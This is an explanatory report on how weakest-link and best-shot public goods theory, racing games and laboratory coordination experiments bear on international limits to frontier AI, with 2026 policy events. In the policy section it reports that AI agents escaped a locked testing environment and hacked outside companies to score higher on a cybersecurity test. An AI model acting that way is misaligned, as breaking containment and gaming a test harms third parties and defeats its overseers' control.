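# The weakest-link structure of global AI safety and the problem of the single defector

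## Public goods, aggregation rules and limits on frontier AI

Global AI safety has a weakest-link structure to the extent that everyone's protection depends on the least careful actor. Where that is so, one state that permits what all the others forbid can undo their caution. Such a state is a defector, as is one that accepts a limit and then breaks it. Economists developed the idea of a weakest link before the worry about AI arose, as part of the theory of public goods. That theory deals with why people often fail to pay for things they all want.

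### How contributions combine

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can shut out people who did not contribute. A lighthouse is the standard example. Its beam is as bright for the tenth ship as for the first, and the keeper cannot hide it from a captain who paid nothing. Each captain therefore has a reason to free ride, or let the others pay, and if enough captains do so, the lighthouse goes unfunded. A government can get around the problem by taxing the captains, but states have no government above them. A lower risk of AI catastrophe fits the definition well, because if American and Chinese developers hold back and the danger falls, it falls for Brazil too, whatever Brazil did.

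Economists used to assume that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that they can combine in many other ways. The aggregation rule, for which economists' older term is the "social composition function", determines how separate contributions combine into the amount everyone gets. A public good is called a summation good when contributions add up.

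The usual illustration of a weakest-link good is a sea wall around a low island, where each household builds the stretch in front of its own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch and floods everybody. A household that builds three metres high between neighbours who stopped at one metre has wasted two metres of wall. In his abstract, Hirshleifer uses the links of a chain instead, and observes that each person in such a situation has a veto over the total.

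The supply of a best-shot good depends on the largest contribution rather than the smallest. Hirshleifer associates it with a single prize of overwhelming importance that anyone's effort might win. If ten laboratories each develop a vaccine and one vaccine is excellent, the world gets that one, and the nine weaker candidates add nothing.

In this invented example, three contributors give 3, 5 and 8 units. The last column shows what is left if the smallest contributor gives nothing.

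| Aggregation rule | Amount everyone gets | Amount if the 3 drops to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Summation (the total) | 16 | 13 |
| Weakest-link (the minimum) | 3 | 0 |
| Best-shot (the maximum) | 8 | 8 |

The same dropout removes less than a fifth of a summation good, all of a weakest-link good and none of a best-shot good. The harm that one defector does therefore depends heavily on the aggregation rule, even before considering the defector's size or recklessness.

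Real cases often fall between these rules. With a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution counts most, but extra effort by others partly makes up for it. With a better-shot good, the largest contribution counts most, but smaller ones still add something. With a threshold good, such as a bridge, nobody benefits until total contributions reach a minimum.

For AI, the contribution is restraint, which means keeping to a limit, so a state contributes less as its systems become more capable. Suppose three states have AI systems with capabilities of 2, 2 and 9 on a scale that stops at 10, and suppose the danger to everyone depends on the most capable system (own illustration again). The danger is then the maximum, 9. If each state's restraint is measured as its distance below the top of the scale, the three contributions are 8, 8 and 1, and the safety that everyone gets is the minimum, 1. Saying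 that the danger depends on the most capable system is therefore equivalent to saying that safety is a weakest-link good. Whether the dangers of AI do depend on the most capable system is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs from one danger to another.

### Two games of restraint

The aggregation rule determines what everyone gets from a given set of contributions. Game theory analyzes what each state will choose to contribute. Its basic tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. This makes an equilibrium stable, but not necessarily good for any player.

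Suppose two states, A and B, can each restrain or race, where racing means developing AI past the limit. In both tables below, which are own illustrations, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same payoffs. The only Nash equilibrium is that both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both restrained. Promising to restrain does not help, since each would gain by breaking the promise. Something outside the game, such as a penalty, has to change the payoffs.

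Now lower a single payoff. A state that races while the other restrains gets 3 instead of 5:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, or assurance game, named for a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Each state does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is therefore the better choice only when p is above two thirds. Two states that both want restraint can still end up racing because neither is sure enough of the other, so they need good evidence about each other more than they need penalties.

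Much of the argument about slowing AI down is about that one number. People who think a lone racer would win a decisive advantage at little risk to itself will set it at 5, while those who think the racer could lose control of its own system and be destroyed along with everyone else will set it at 3 or less. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the pessimistic reading in its headline. That reading may be right, but we can't infer the payoffs from the fact that companies are racing, because racing is an equilibrium of both games.

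In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present a model in which the danger determines which game the players are in. Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (flat out). Safety research advances at a fixed speed between the two. The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Once it is above that level, a disaster may strike that permanently ends both firms' profits, and the risk per unit of time never falls, and may rise, as the gap widens. Until a disaster strikes, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

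The result depends on the level of risk. When risk is low, both firms race, and no equilibrium of the type that Fudenberg and Koh mainly study keeps them at a safe pace permanently. At the lowest risks, the two firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they face no dilemma, but they endanger everyone else. At intermediate risk, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both equilibria, much as in the stag hunt. When risk is high, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that care only about profit hold back.

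This theorem is about two firms that can observe each other's progress, and it doesn't estimate how dangerous frontier AI is. Fudenberg and Koh think that it might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built for a while. But the firms in their model ignore the damage a disaster would do to anyone else, and pacing would be easier if they counted even part of it. The model shows that two rivals can restrain themselves without a government if both believe that the danger is large and that it would hit them too.

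### Who wants a limit on frontier AI

A frontier AI limit is a rule that caps, pauses or sets conditions on the development of the most capable AI systems. Governments that have tried to define "most capable" have mostly used computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework both use a marker of about 10²⁶ operations. It proposes a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ as an international reference point.

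Existing rules impose conditions on AI developers but do not limit how capable their models can be. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers give the US government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release. As GCSP notes, the order rejects compulsory licensing.

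Pressure for something stronger grew over the summer of 2026, much of it from inside the industry. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it might be necessary to pace AI development so that society had time to adjust. A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

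The signatories' request is fairly modest. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they want the means to slow down in case that ever becomes necessary. OpenAI's statement of support, which the blogger thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also places the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

The earlier statements had left the date open, but in September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models now, so that work on preventing the risks can catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because companies increasingly use AI systems to build the next ones, and because the July break-in showed what agents might do on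 a larger scale once they are more capable. He thought even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The last step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Under the plan, no slowdown may let China overtake the United States and its allies, so Amodei supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. For an American developer, the single-defector problem is that the leaders can slow down only as far as their lead allows, unless the country behind them slows down too.

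Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the proposal. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. Some critics suspect the companies' motives, and Fudenberg and Koh cite the warning that government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms.

The two governments that matter most rejected the idea. The commentator Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing said Amodei was working from a "Cold War playbook". Both responded as though restraint would benefit the other side, which is how players talk when they believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

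### What states have agreed

In September, Trump brought together top executives, who signed a voluntary accord on AI at the White House. The accord deals mainly with self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times. Companies' promises about their own conduct don't bind other states, so the accord does nothing about a foreign defector.

In the same month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither announcement mentions a limit on development. Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected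 the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

At that summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent said afterwards that this had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced chips. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice. Trump also said that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump,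 Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). His tone was warmer than in September, but no rule has followed so far.

Multilateral efforts are at an earlier stage. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to agree on a common framework within a year, with independent testing of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. He wants compatible national approaches rather than a single set of global rules. The closing declaration was a political appeal, and there was no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The UN's experience with the narrower subject of autonomous weapons is not encouraging. Those discussions go back to 2013, as Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalls in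 an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. Shortly before the Barbados summit, the states negotiating in Geneva managed only to extend their talks until 2028.

As of early December 2026, no treaty requires the United States or China to keep to any limit on frontier AI. The EU's AI Act binds only those who do business in the EU. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit what anyone may build. Any global limit would have to start from voluntary promises and national laws that differ from one another. There is a fair chance that some state would stay outside it, which raises the question of what the others would gain by holding back.

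## How states choose when the lowest or the highest effort decides

When one state does not accept a limit, the others have to decide how much restraint is still worthwhile. Economists have worked out that, for weakest-link goods, what players do in that position depends mostly on how alike they are.

### Matching the lowest contribution

Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, write the payoff of player i as

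Bᵢ(Q) − Cᵢ(qᵢ), with Q = min(q₁, …, qₙ)

Here qᵢ is what player i contributes and Q is the amount of the good that everyone gets. Player i bears the cost Cᵢ of its own contribution, but its benefit Bᵢ depends only on the smallest contribution. Benefits rise with Q at a steady or slowing rate, while each further unit contributed costs more than the last. For every player, the first unit is worth its cost.

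Suppose player i could set one level for all players, itself included. It would raise the level until one more unit brought it as much benefit as cost, where Bᵢ′(q) = Cᵢ′(q). This is the player's stand-alone level, which the papers call its "autarky level". The player wants more of the good when the level is below this point and less when it is above.

In the actual game, player i controls only its own contribution. Let m be the lowest contribution among the others. Giving more than m raises player i's cost but leaves Q at m, while giving less lowers Q. If m is below player i's stand-alone level, each unit it cuts loses it more benefit than it saves in cost, so it gives exactly m. If m is above that level, player i gives only its stand-alone level, which sets Q for everyone. Its best response is therefore the smaller of m and its stand-alone level.

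In equilibrium, all players contribute the same amount, since nobody gives more than the lowest contribution. That amount cannot exceed any player's stand-alone level, or that player would cut back. Every common level from zero up to the lowest stand-alone level meets both conditions, so each is a Nash equilibrium. Zero is an equilibrium because a single stretch of sea wall is useless if nobody else builds. All the players prefer the highest equilibrium, because at any lower level each of them still wants more.

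In an example constructed for this report, states A, B and C value each unit of safety at 2, 4 and 6 respectively, and contributing q units reduces a state's payoff by q²/2. Their stand-alone levels are therefore also 2, 4 and 6. The table shows their payoffs when all three contribute the same amount.

| Common level | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
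| 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 5 | −2.5 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 |

The equilibrium levels run from 0 to 2. The three states' combined payoff would be highest at 4, but A's own payoff would fall from 2 to 0 there. A can prevent this simply by contributing 2. B and C then contribute 2 as well, because contributing more would gain them nothing. The least interested player therefore has a veto over every level above its own stand-alone level. Hirshleifer drew the two-player case in a 1985 correction to his original article. The equilibrium is at the lower player's limit, and the efficient level is somewhere between the two players' limits. In that range, one player can gain only at the other's expense.

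If all three states valued safety at 4 instead, the best equilibrium would be 4, which is also the level with the highest total payoff. Caparrós and Finus prove that this holds whenever the players are identical. Such players need to coordinate on the best equilibrium, but they don't need a treaty that makes anyone act against its own interest. Players with different preferences have conflicting interests, which talking won't remove. One remedy is to pay the least interested player to do more. Simon Vicary explored such payments in 1990, and Richard Cornes in 1993. According to Caparrós and Finus's summary of this work, a gift can leave even the giver better off if the players' preferences differ enough.

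If every major state feared the same catastrophe from frontier AI equally, the problem would be mainly one of mutual assurance. But if one of them thinks the danger is small and makes less effort, that effort sets the level of safety for all.

### Which equilibrium the players reach

The theory so far allows a range of outcomes, including zero effort. Hirshleifer expected players to settle on the best equilibrium, and Caparrós and Finus assume for most of their paper that they do. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives a reason to expect this when two players move in turn and the second can see what the first has done. The first mover knows that the second will match its effort up to the second's stand-alone level. It gains nothing by exceeding the stand-alone level of the less interested player and has no need to settle for less, so only the best equilibrium remains. A state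 that wants more restraint therefore has some reason to go first, provided that the others can verify what it did.

With simultaneous moves there is less ground for optimism. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, point out that experiments have not supported the idea that players pick the best equilibrium. They also offer a theoretical reason for doubt, which comes from weaker-link goods. Their formula for the amount of the good is

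G = (g₁^ρ + … + gₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1, G is the sum of the contributions. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, G approaches the smallest contribution. For ρ below 1 (excluding zero, where the formula is undefined), Cornes and Hartley prove under standard assumptions about preferences that the game has exactly one equilibrium. The pure weakest-link game has many equilibria because its payoffs have a kink. A player who raises their contribution alone gains nothing, while one who lowers it alone loses the full unit, so almost any common level is an equilibrium. A weaker-link good has no kink because every contribution still changes the total somewhat.

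For identical players, this single equilibrium does not approach the best weakest-link equilibrium as ρ falls. When n of them contribute equally to a good that is almost weakest-link, one extra unit from one player raises G by only about 1/n of a unit. Each player gives up a whole unit for that fraction, so each stops contributing before reaching the best weakest-link level. In a numerical example of their formula (own illustration), each player has a budget of 12 and a payoff equal to the money it keeps multiplied by G. In the best weakest-link equilibrium each player contributes 6, however many players there are. In the limit of the weaker-link equilibria each contributes 12/(n + 1), which is 4 for two players, 2 for five and 1 for eleven.

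The result that identical states just need to coordinate holds only when safety exactly equals the smallest contribution. If safety is close to that minimum but not equal to it, even identical states contribute too little, and the shortfall grows with the number of states.

### When contributions add up

Under summation, by contrast, a player gives less when others give more. In Varian's version, where each unit of effort costs the same, a player gives the difference between its stand-alone level and what the others supply. A state with a stand-alone level of 4 gives 4 if the others give nothing, 1 if they give 3, and nothing once they give 4. The player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost ends up supplying all the effort, and the rest free-ride. When each additional unit costs more, as Caparrós and Finus assume, the free-riding is less extreme, but players still reduce their effort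 as others increase theirs.

If a defector cuts its contribution to a weakest-link good, the other states have a reason to cut theirs too, whereas with a summation good they would have a reason to make up part of the loss.

Hirshleifer found that groups underprovide a public good much less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and more under the best-shot rule. Free-riding is hard under the weakest-link rule because the sea can come through your own stretch of wall if you build it too low. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

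### When the highest effort decides

Only the largest contribution to a best-shot good counts, so anything a second contributor spends is wasted. Cornes and Hartley show that in every equilibrium exactly one player provides the good, at the level it would choose if it were alone, and everyone else gives nothing. Often any of several players could be the provider.

Consider again states A, B and C from the table (still own illustration). Suppose B alone provides its 4 units. C would like 6, but it would have to provide all six itself, because B's four add nothing to a larger effort. That would leave C with 36 − 18 = 18, whereas it gets 24 by relying on B's 4. So C does nothing, and B providing 4 alone is an equilibrium. C providing 6 alone is also an equilibrium, because B then gets 24 without acting. Each would rather the other provided the effort, since B gets 24 if C does and only 8 if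 it acts itself, while C gets 24 if B does and 18 if it acts itself. A cannot be the sole provider in equilibrium, because its 2 units would give C only 12, and C would then step in.

When the highest effort decides, the states disagree over which of them should make that effort, and none of them has a veto. A's indifference, which fixed the outcome of the weakest-link game, has no effect here.

Varian disagrees about which player provides the effort. He treats the best-shot case as equivalent to summation, so the player with the highest benefit-cost ratio always provides it. That seems wrong for players who are fairly similar. Under summation, a player who wants more effort can add to what another has provided, but under the best-shot rule it has to supply the whole of the larger amount itself, and it may prefer to accept the smaller one. Cornes and Hartley's account allows for this.

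They also show that a transfer of income can settle who provides the good. Two players have 8 units of income each, and a player's payoff is the income it keeps multiplied by the amount of the good. The one who provides spends 4 and gets 16, while the free-rider gets 32. If the player who expects to provide gives 4 units to the other, their incomes become 4 and 12. The richer player then always provides, and it spends 6. The giver gets 24 instead of 16, and the receiver gets 36 instead of 32.

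Without such a deal, each player may wait for someone else to act. *Group efforts when performance is determined by the “best shot”* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2014) studies identical players who choose their efforts at random from the same distribution, so nobody knows who will do the most. As the number of active players rises, each tends to do less, and the best effort also tends to fall.

### When costs are secret

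The analysis so far assumes that the players know each other's costs and benefits, but governments usually don't. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, start from two countries that each try to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy. The enemy will go to the less guarded source, and neither country knows the other's cost of guarding.

Each player in their model knows its own cost per unit, c, and knows only the odds for everyone else's. With known costs, a player wants the level at which the marginal benefit v′(g) equals c. But an extra unit is useful only if all the others give at least as much. A player whose contribution varies with its cost therefore chooses g so that

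v′(g) = c / H(c)

where H(c) is the probability that every other player has a cost of c or less. Since H(c) is below 1 for all but the highest possible cost, the player stops short of the level it wants. Barbieri and Malueg prove that even the best equilibrium is inefficient, and this is true of players who are identical before they learn their costs. Merely not knowing who the weakest link is makes everyone hold back.

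The loss from not knowing other countries' costs can be large, as one of the paper's examples shows when numbers are added (own illustration). Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, the chance that a country's cost is below c is √c, and the benefit is G − G²/2, where G is the level of the good. A country with a cost of 0.25 would like a level of 0.75, but with one partner whose cost it doesn't know, it contributes only 0.5. The expected level is one third, compared with one half if both costs were known. With a third country of the same kind, the only equilibrium is zero, although the three would reach 0.4 on average if costs were known. The fall all the way to zero depends on these numbers, but adding partners generally lowers contributions because it becomes more likely that at least one partner will contribute too little.

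Talking can help, even when countries can't check each other's claims. If each country can announce its exact cost, there is an equilibrium in which they all tell the truth and contribute what the highest-cost country wants. That country has no reason to lie, since it gets the level it prefers, and the others' reports don't affect the outcome. But talking fails if countries can say only whether their costs are favourable or unfavourable, because each will always claim that they are favourable to get the others to do more. By this logic, the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to open for reporting AI incidents would build little confidence if it carried only general reassurance.

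The published version of this work, *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019), adds that lowering even one player's costs benefits everybody, so sharing technology can raise the level for all, although in some cases it has no effect. Surprisingly, making the players more alike can leave them worse off. *Voluntary public good provision with private information using order statistics* (Barbieri, 2017) finds that greater dependence on the weakest player can raise the amount provided if the marginal cost of effort climbs fast enough.

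### When the good is a probability

A state can keep every promise and still suffer an accident, so safety may be more naturally treated as a probability. Varian's model applies this idea to computer systems whose reliability depends on the people who build and run them. Player i gains vᵢ if the system works, which happens with probability P, and loses cᵢ for each unit of effort it makes. Depending on the aggregation rule, P rises with the smallest effort, the total effort or the largest effort.

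The matching argument carries over, and the outcome depends on the ratio of value to cost. Suppose that the probability of success is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the effort that counts (own illustration). A player's preferred probability is then 1 − c/v, where v is the value the player places on success and c is the cost of a unit of effort. If three players have ratios of value to cost of 2, 10 and 100, the probability is 99 per cent under summation, because the player with the highest ratio supplies all the effort, but at most 50 per cent under the weakest-link rule, because the player with the lowest ratio limits the effort that counts.

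In Varian's analysis, adding players does not change the level of a weakest-link good if all players are identical. If their costs vary at random, the lowest cost is likely to fall and the highest to rise as the group grows. Reliability therefore improves under summation, where the lowest-cost player determines it, but worsens under the weakest-link rule, where the highest-cost player does.

He proposes a negligence rule, which sets a standard of care and makes only those who fall below it pay damages. Everyone meeting the standard is then an equilibrium, and the standard gives the players one of the many equilibria to aim for. Making a careless player compensate the other for any failure doesn't work for a weakest-link good, because the good needs effort from both players, and a player who expects full compensation stops making an effort. States have no court above them to enforce a negligence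 rule, but a published limit on frontier AI could still give them a common equilibrium to aim for.

### What the low stretch of wall gains

These models rest on strong assumptions. The economist Michael Brooks objects that in most of the usual examples of weakest-link goods, people don't have to settle for the protection that the smallest contribution provides. A household on the low island could put its house on stilts. Where such private protection works, the least careful neighbour no longer determines how safe everyone is, though each household may pay more than its share of the cost of a common wall.

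An assumption about motives may matter more for AI. In the formula Bᵢ(Q) − Cᵢ(qᵢ), a player who contributes less than the others gains only the cost it saves, and that saving is the same whatever the others do. If A in the table drops from 2 to 1 while B and C stay at 2, it saves 1.5 in cost but loses 2 in safety, so defecting leaves it worse off. The stag hunt has the same structure, since the lone racer gets 3 and would have got 4 by restraining.

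This formula cannot produce the prisoner's dilemma, where the lone racer gets 5. That dilemma requires a prize for being ahead, such as markets or military power, which is largest when everyone else holds back. A state might get richer by developing AI while its rivals hold back, but a household doesn't get richer because its neighbours built their stretches of wall higher than its own.

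## What laboratory groups do in weakest-link games

A weakest-link game has many equilibria, and theory alone doesn't settle which one people will reach. Since the 1980s, economists have tried to find out by having volunteers, mostly students, play such games for cash.

### Free riding under the three rules

Hirshleifer predicted that free riding is mildest under the weakest-link rule and worst under the best-shot rule. He and the economist Glenn Harrison tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), in which subjects played under all three rules. When the subjects moved in turn, their behaviour strongly confirmed the prediction. When they chose simultaneously, by sealed bid, they got only part of the way to the theoretically ideal outcomes.

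Varian's argument about players who move in turn predicts the better results there. But these subjects played in pairs, and later experiments showed that pairs do unusually well in weakest-link games.

### Large groups sink to the bottom

Most later work copies the design of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes it in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University played for several rounds. In each round every player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and afterwards the players usually learned only the lowest effort in the group. A player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their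 own. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, print the payoffs as whole numbers:

| Own effort | Lowest is 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | | | | | | |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | | | | | |
| 3 | 50 | 70 | 90 | | | | |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | | | |
| 5 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 | | |
| 6 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | |
| 7 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 | 130 |

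If everyone chooses 7, everyone gets 130, and a player who then drops to 6 gets only 120. So nobody is tempted to cheat, and 7 is clearly best for the whole group. But a player who chooses 7 gets just 10 if anyone else chooses 1, while a player who chooses 1 gets 70 whatever the others do.

Choices in the large groups were widely scattered at first but fell quickly, and by the tenth round 72 per cent of the players were choosing 1. Van Huyck and his co-authors then made effort free for some of the same groups, which removed the risk from choosing 7. Immediately, 84 per cent chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 per cent did, which suggests that the subjects understood the game. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84 per cent were choosing 1 within five rounds, even though they had just seen nearly everyone choose 7.

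Pairs did far better than larger groups with the same payoffs, provided the partners stayed together. Among players with a fixed partner, 90 per cent reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, efforts drifted with no clear trend. Crawford thinks that players in fixed pairs, unlike those who changed partners, chose partly to influence their partner's next choice. This hardly works in a group of 15, because the others can't see one player's higher effort as long as anyone else's stays low.

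Group size alone does not explain the collapse. In a companion experiment with groups of nine, payoffs depended on the median effort instead of the lowest. Those groups nearly always settled within ten rounds on whatever the median had been in the first round. One player choosing a low effort can reduce the minimum to the lowest level without changing the median.

Other researchers have repeated the result many times. Caparrós, Blanco and colleagues, in *Team Formation in Coordination Games with Fixed Neighborhoods*, used the same payoffs, and average effort in their groups fell below 2. But collapse isn't inevitable. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, had eight groups of eight play for 30 rounds. Four groups quickly fell towards 1, but three coordinated on 7 for a while in the middle of the experiment, and one kept its lowest effort at 3 towards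 the end. None of their groups of 24 ever coordinated on 7.

### How reliable the others have to be

A simple calculation of my own illustrates why large groups are so fragile. Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, and let p be the chance that nobody chooses 1. Choosing 7 then earns 130p + 10(1 − p) on average, which is more than the guaranteed 70 from choosing 1 only if p is above one half.

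With a single partner, the partner must be more than 50 per cent reliable. With seven others who decide independently, each must be more than about 90.6 per cent reliable, because the probability that all seven choose 7 is the seventh power of that figure and must exceed one half. The third column of the table assumes that the benefit from each unit of the group's lowest effort is ten times the cost of a unit, instead of twice as in the experiment. Choosing 7 is then worthwhile whenever p is above one tenth.

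| Number of others | Reliability needed from each (benefit twice the cost) | Reliability needed from each (benefit ten times the cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 7 | 90.6% | 72.0% |
| 15 | 95.5% | 85.8% |
| 99 | 99.3% | 97.7% |

The same people can therefore be reliable enough for a small group but not for a larger one. If everyone is 95 per cent reliable, choosing 7 earns a player about 94 on average in a group of eight and about 66 in a group of sixteen. A sensible player would choose 7 in the first group and 1 in the second.

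The third column is relevant to AI because a state that fears a catastrophe has much more to lose, relative to what it gives up through restraint, than a student playing for cents. High stakes make restraint worthwhile even when partners are fairly unreliable. But this effect weakens as the group grows. With 99 others, a fivefold increase in the benefit lowers the reliability required of each by less than two percentage points. This calculation applies when the others fail independently. If the same events would make several fail together, the chance that none fails is higher, so each can be somewhat less reliable.

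### Allowing for mistakes

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium every player chooses perfectly and counts on the others to do the same. The quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, drops that assumption. Players choose every option with some probability, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the usual version, the probability of choosing effort x is

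P(x) = e^(λu(x)) / Σ e^(λu(y))

where u(x) is the average payoff from x and the sum runs over all the available efforts y. The parameter λ measures how sensitive players are to payoffs. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows without limit they stop making mistakes. What makes this an equilibrium is that the payoffs u(x) already take everyone's mistakes into account: each player responds, imperfectly, to the imperfect choices that the others actually make.

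If all the players in a group of eight choose at random (own illustration), the chance that none of the seven others picks 1 is (6/7)⁷, or about 34 per cent. Choosing 1 still brings 70, while choosing 2 brings 66.8 on average and choosing 7 only about 19. Players who pay even slight attention to payoffs will therefore lean towards 1, which makes a minimum of 1 more likely and leads everyone to lean further. Caparrós and Finus report that even at very low values of λ, players in equilibrium choose 1 with a probability above 99 per cent.

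Pairs face no such pull, because the best choice against one partner who chooses at random is 4, which earns 82.9 on average. That fits the results for pairs whose members changed every round, where choices drifted in no clear direction.

Crawford explains the collapse as a result of learning. Players learn from experience, and the choice that currently earns the most becomes more common, even if nobody works out the odds of each other's mistakes. In a large group, once one person chooses 1, that person earns more than anyone who chose a higher number, so low effort spreads. The experiments above don't clearly show whether fear or learning causes the collapse, and both may contribute. In either case, the group can end up at the lowest effort level without the players being selfish or confused.

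### When nobody knows how much is enough

The players in these games knew exactly what each level of effort would bring, but with frontier AI, nobody knows how much restraint is needed to avert a disaster. An experiment at the Vienna Center for Experimental Economics reproduced this uncertainty. Students in groups of ten had 20 tokens each, and everyone in the group lost €15 if contributions fell short of a threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to contribute at least the threshold amount. Under summation, the group's total had to reach ten times that amount.

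Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens per person. Others knew only that it was between 14 and 16, or between 10 and 20, with every whole number equally likely (the summation groups faced the corresponding range for the total). Before contributing, the players exchanged non-binding pledges. The table gives the average chance that a group reached its threshold.

| Threshold per player | Weakest-link | Summation |
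|---|---|---|
| Known to be 15 | 90% | 60% |
| Between 14 and 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Between 10 and 20 | 15% | 50% |

The weakest-link groups did very well when the threshold was known, because everyone knew exactly what to contribute. Even a narrow range of uncertainty about the threshold halved their success. When contributions were summed instead, uncertainty made no statistically significant difference.

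Average contributions hardly changed under either rule. The weakest-link groups failed because of a small minority of members. Under the widest uncertainty, 5 per cent of members contributed nothing, and 17 per cent contributed fewer than 15 tokens. In four groups out of ten, at least one member gave less than the lowest possible threshold, which made failure certain. Under summation, generous members could make up for such low contributions.

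Pledges helped a great deal. In an earlier round without them, the weakest-link groups had a 30 per cent chance of success when they knew the threshold and a 2 per cent chance when they knew only that it lay between 10 and 20. Under the weakest-link rule with a known threshold, 77 per cent of players contributed exactly what they had pledged.

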